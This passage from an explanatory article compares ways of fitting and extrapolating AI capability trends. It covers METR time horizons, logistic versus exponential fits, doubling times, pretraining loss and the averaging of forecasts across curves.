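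Part of the break may come from the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In these estimates, difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, the record rose from 3.6 minutes in November 2023 to 60 minutes in February 2025, so the record-setting systems passed through this easier range during the period in which most analyses place the break. The scale cannot explain why the horizon kept growing fast afterwards.

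### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the METR data are also compatible with a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to 15 record-setting systems and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Systems from that spring and summer had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the fitted ceiling is about three and a half hours.

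The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, while this error is in minutes, so recent systems account for most of it. A forecast that is 10% off for a system at 173 minutes adds about 300 to the total squared error, while a forecast of zero for a 5.4-minute system adds 29. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and that they scored the curves on the data used to fit them.

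They also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve. The base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was due to pass its own in June 2026. The product of the components can look exponential as long as a new one takes off when an old one levels off, so continued growth depends on further breakthroughs. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

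METR objects to logistic fits because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, too late for Ge and colleagues' data set, and its first estimate of 289 minutes was above the single S-curve's ceiling, although the interval also included values below it. In February 2026, the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* gave METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 870 minutes, or 14.5 hours. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, but a correction would have to cut that figure by three quarters to bring it down to the ceiling. The two-component model does little better. Doubling every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025 gives about six and a half hours in July 2026, less than half of the Opus 4.6 figure from five months earlier.

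### What the curves forecast

METR's doubling time for the horizon depends on where the data start. It is 196 days with data from 2019 on, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The table projects each rate forward from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. The hyperbola, which uses illustrative parameters, starts at the 131-day rate and becomes infinite in November 2028.

| Curve | May 2026 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
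|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 14 hours | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 22 hours | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Hyperbola | 17 hours | 97 hours | 580,000 hours |

Two years ahead, the slowest exponential forecasts tasks of less than two working weeks and the fastest forecasts tasks of about 40 weeks. The hyperbola forecasts tasks that would take one person almost 300 years.

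The table also shows why a six-month test could not distinguish the curves. The hyperbola and the 131-day exponential differ by only 21% after six months, while the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the lower end. The two curves differ by a factor of 2.6 after a year and about 2,300 after two.

A later start date makes the fit more responsive but less stable. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days using only the last six months of data, which would multiply the horizon by about 260 in a year. METR's updated estimate for the period since 2023 was 122.6 days (interval 100 to 149). The choice of tasks also has a large effect. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

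*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) examined another weak point, METR's treatment of human working times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were counted. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

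Later data have ruled out the 3.5-hour ceiling but have not distinguished between the faster curves. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Every growing curve in the table is above that limit by November. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and says that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

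### Pretraining loss

The newest dispute concerns a different series, the pretraining loss of language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each next piece of text, which is the log score from earlier sections with the sign reversed. OpenAI calls this log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's figures and proposes that companies use this measure to compare progress and agree on safety standards.

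Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased one. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The faster line covers only about nine months, and the slower one does not fit the earlier models very well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss nearly three years apart, while GPT-4.5 had already scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. He adds that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which affects the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact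 of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that the test data were limited.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) accepts the kink but expects its cause to be temporary. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the results of two years of research at once around March 2026. The steep line is therefore a catch-up, and the slope should fall again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The two explanations fit the same 13 points but make different predictions for 2027, and no model released since has tested either.

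The loss does not move together with the other measures either. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, makes the same point about what loss leaves out.

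The breaks therefore fall in different years. The ECI sped up in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss began falling faster in 2026, without a matching break in the ECI or in METR's index, the MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR researchers' hypothesis, published on 5 December, that the mismatch arises because AI systems differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

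### One break or several

Some of the breaks may be specific to single companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's broader estimate was a rate about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

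In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On the ordinary ECI, the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, and the slope of Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company had one break, and the record for the whole industry followed whichever company was ahead. Anthropic's break could then be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. A forecaster who accepts this account would extrapolate a straight line, while one who expects AI-driven research to keep raising the slope would extrapolate a curve.

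The shape of Anthropic's break is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump with a milder change of slope fits well. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15. At 1.63 times the earlier rate, progress would be about 25 points a year, and the gap between the two forecasts would grow by 4 points a year.

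### An average that nobody has calculated

None of these analyses averages over the curves. Epoch AI comes closest by keeping a set of best fits with several structures, as Occam's window does, but it doesn't weight them or combine their forecasts. On the forum, a reader suggested stating prior odds for one line against two, such as 4 to 1, and updating them with the marginal likelihoods. That would give the weights for an average, but the analysts there chose a single curve.

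In a rough calculation, averaging the three exponentials in the table with equal weights, a form of pooling over starting dates, gives a horizon of 645 hours for November 2027. The fastest curve accounts for more than 80% of that figure. Giving the hyperbola a weight of 1% raises the average to about 6,500 hours, ten times as much, even though the forecaster considers that curve very unlikely.

Averaging the logarithm of the horizon, the scale on which Epoch AI fitted its curves, gives 307 hours for the three exponentials, and adding the hyperbola raises this by only 8%. The median of the mixture is about 255 hours with or without the hyperbola. So for quantities that grow exponentially, the median and range of the mixture are more useful than its mean in hours. They are also less sensitive to the weights, which cannot be estimated precisely from so few independent test periods.

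Averaging over these curves would still not account for the next break. Ge and colleagues think the main question is whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive, and say that it cannot be answered from the data. Epoch AI's list also barely allows for the opposite possibility, that companies exhaust the gains from reinforcement learning. None of its eight curves has a built-in ceiling, and the piecewise line would flatten only after a slowdown had appeared in the data.
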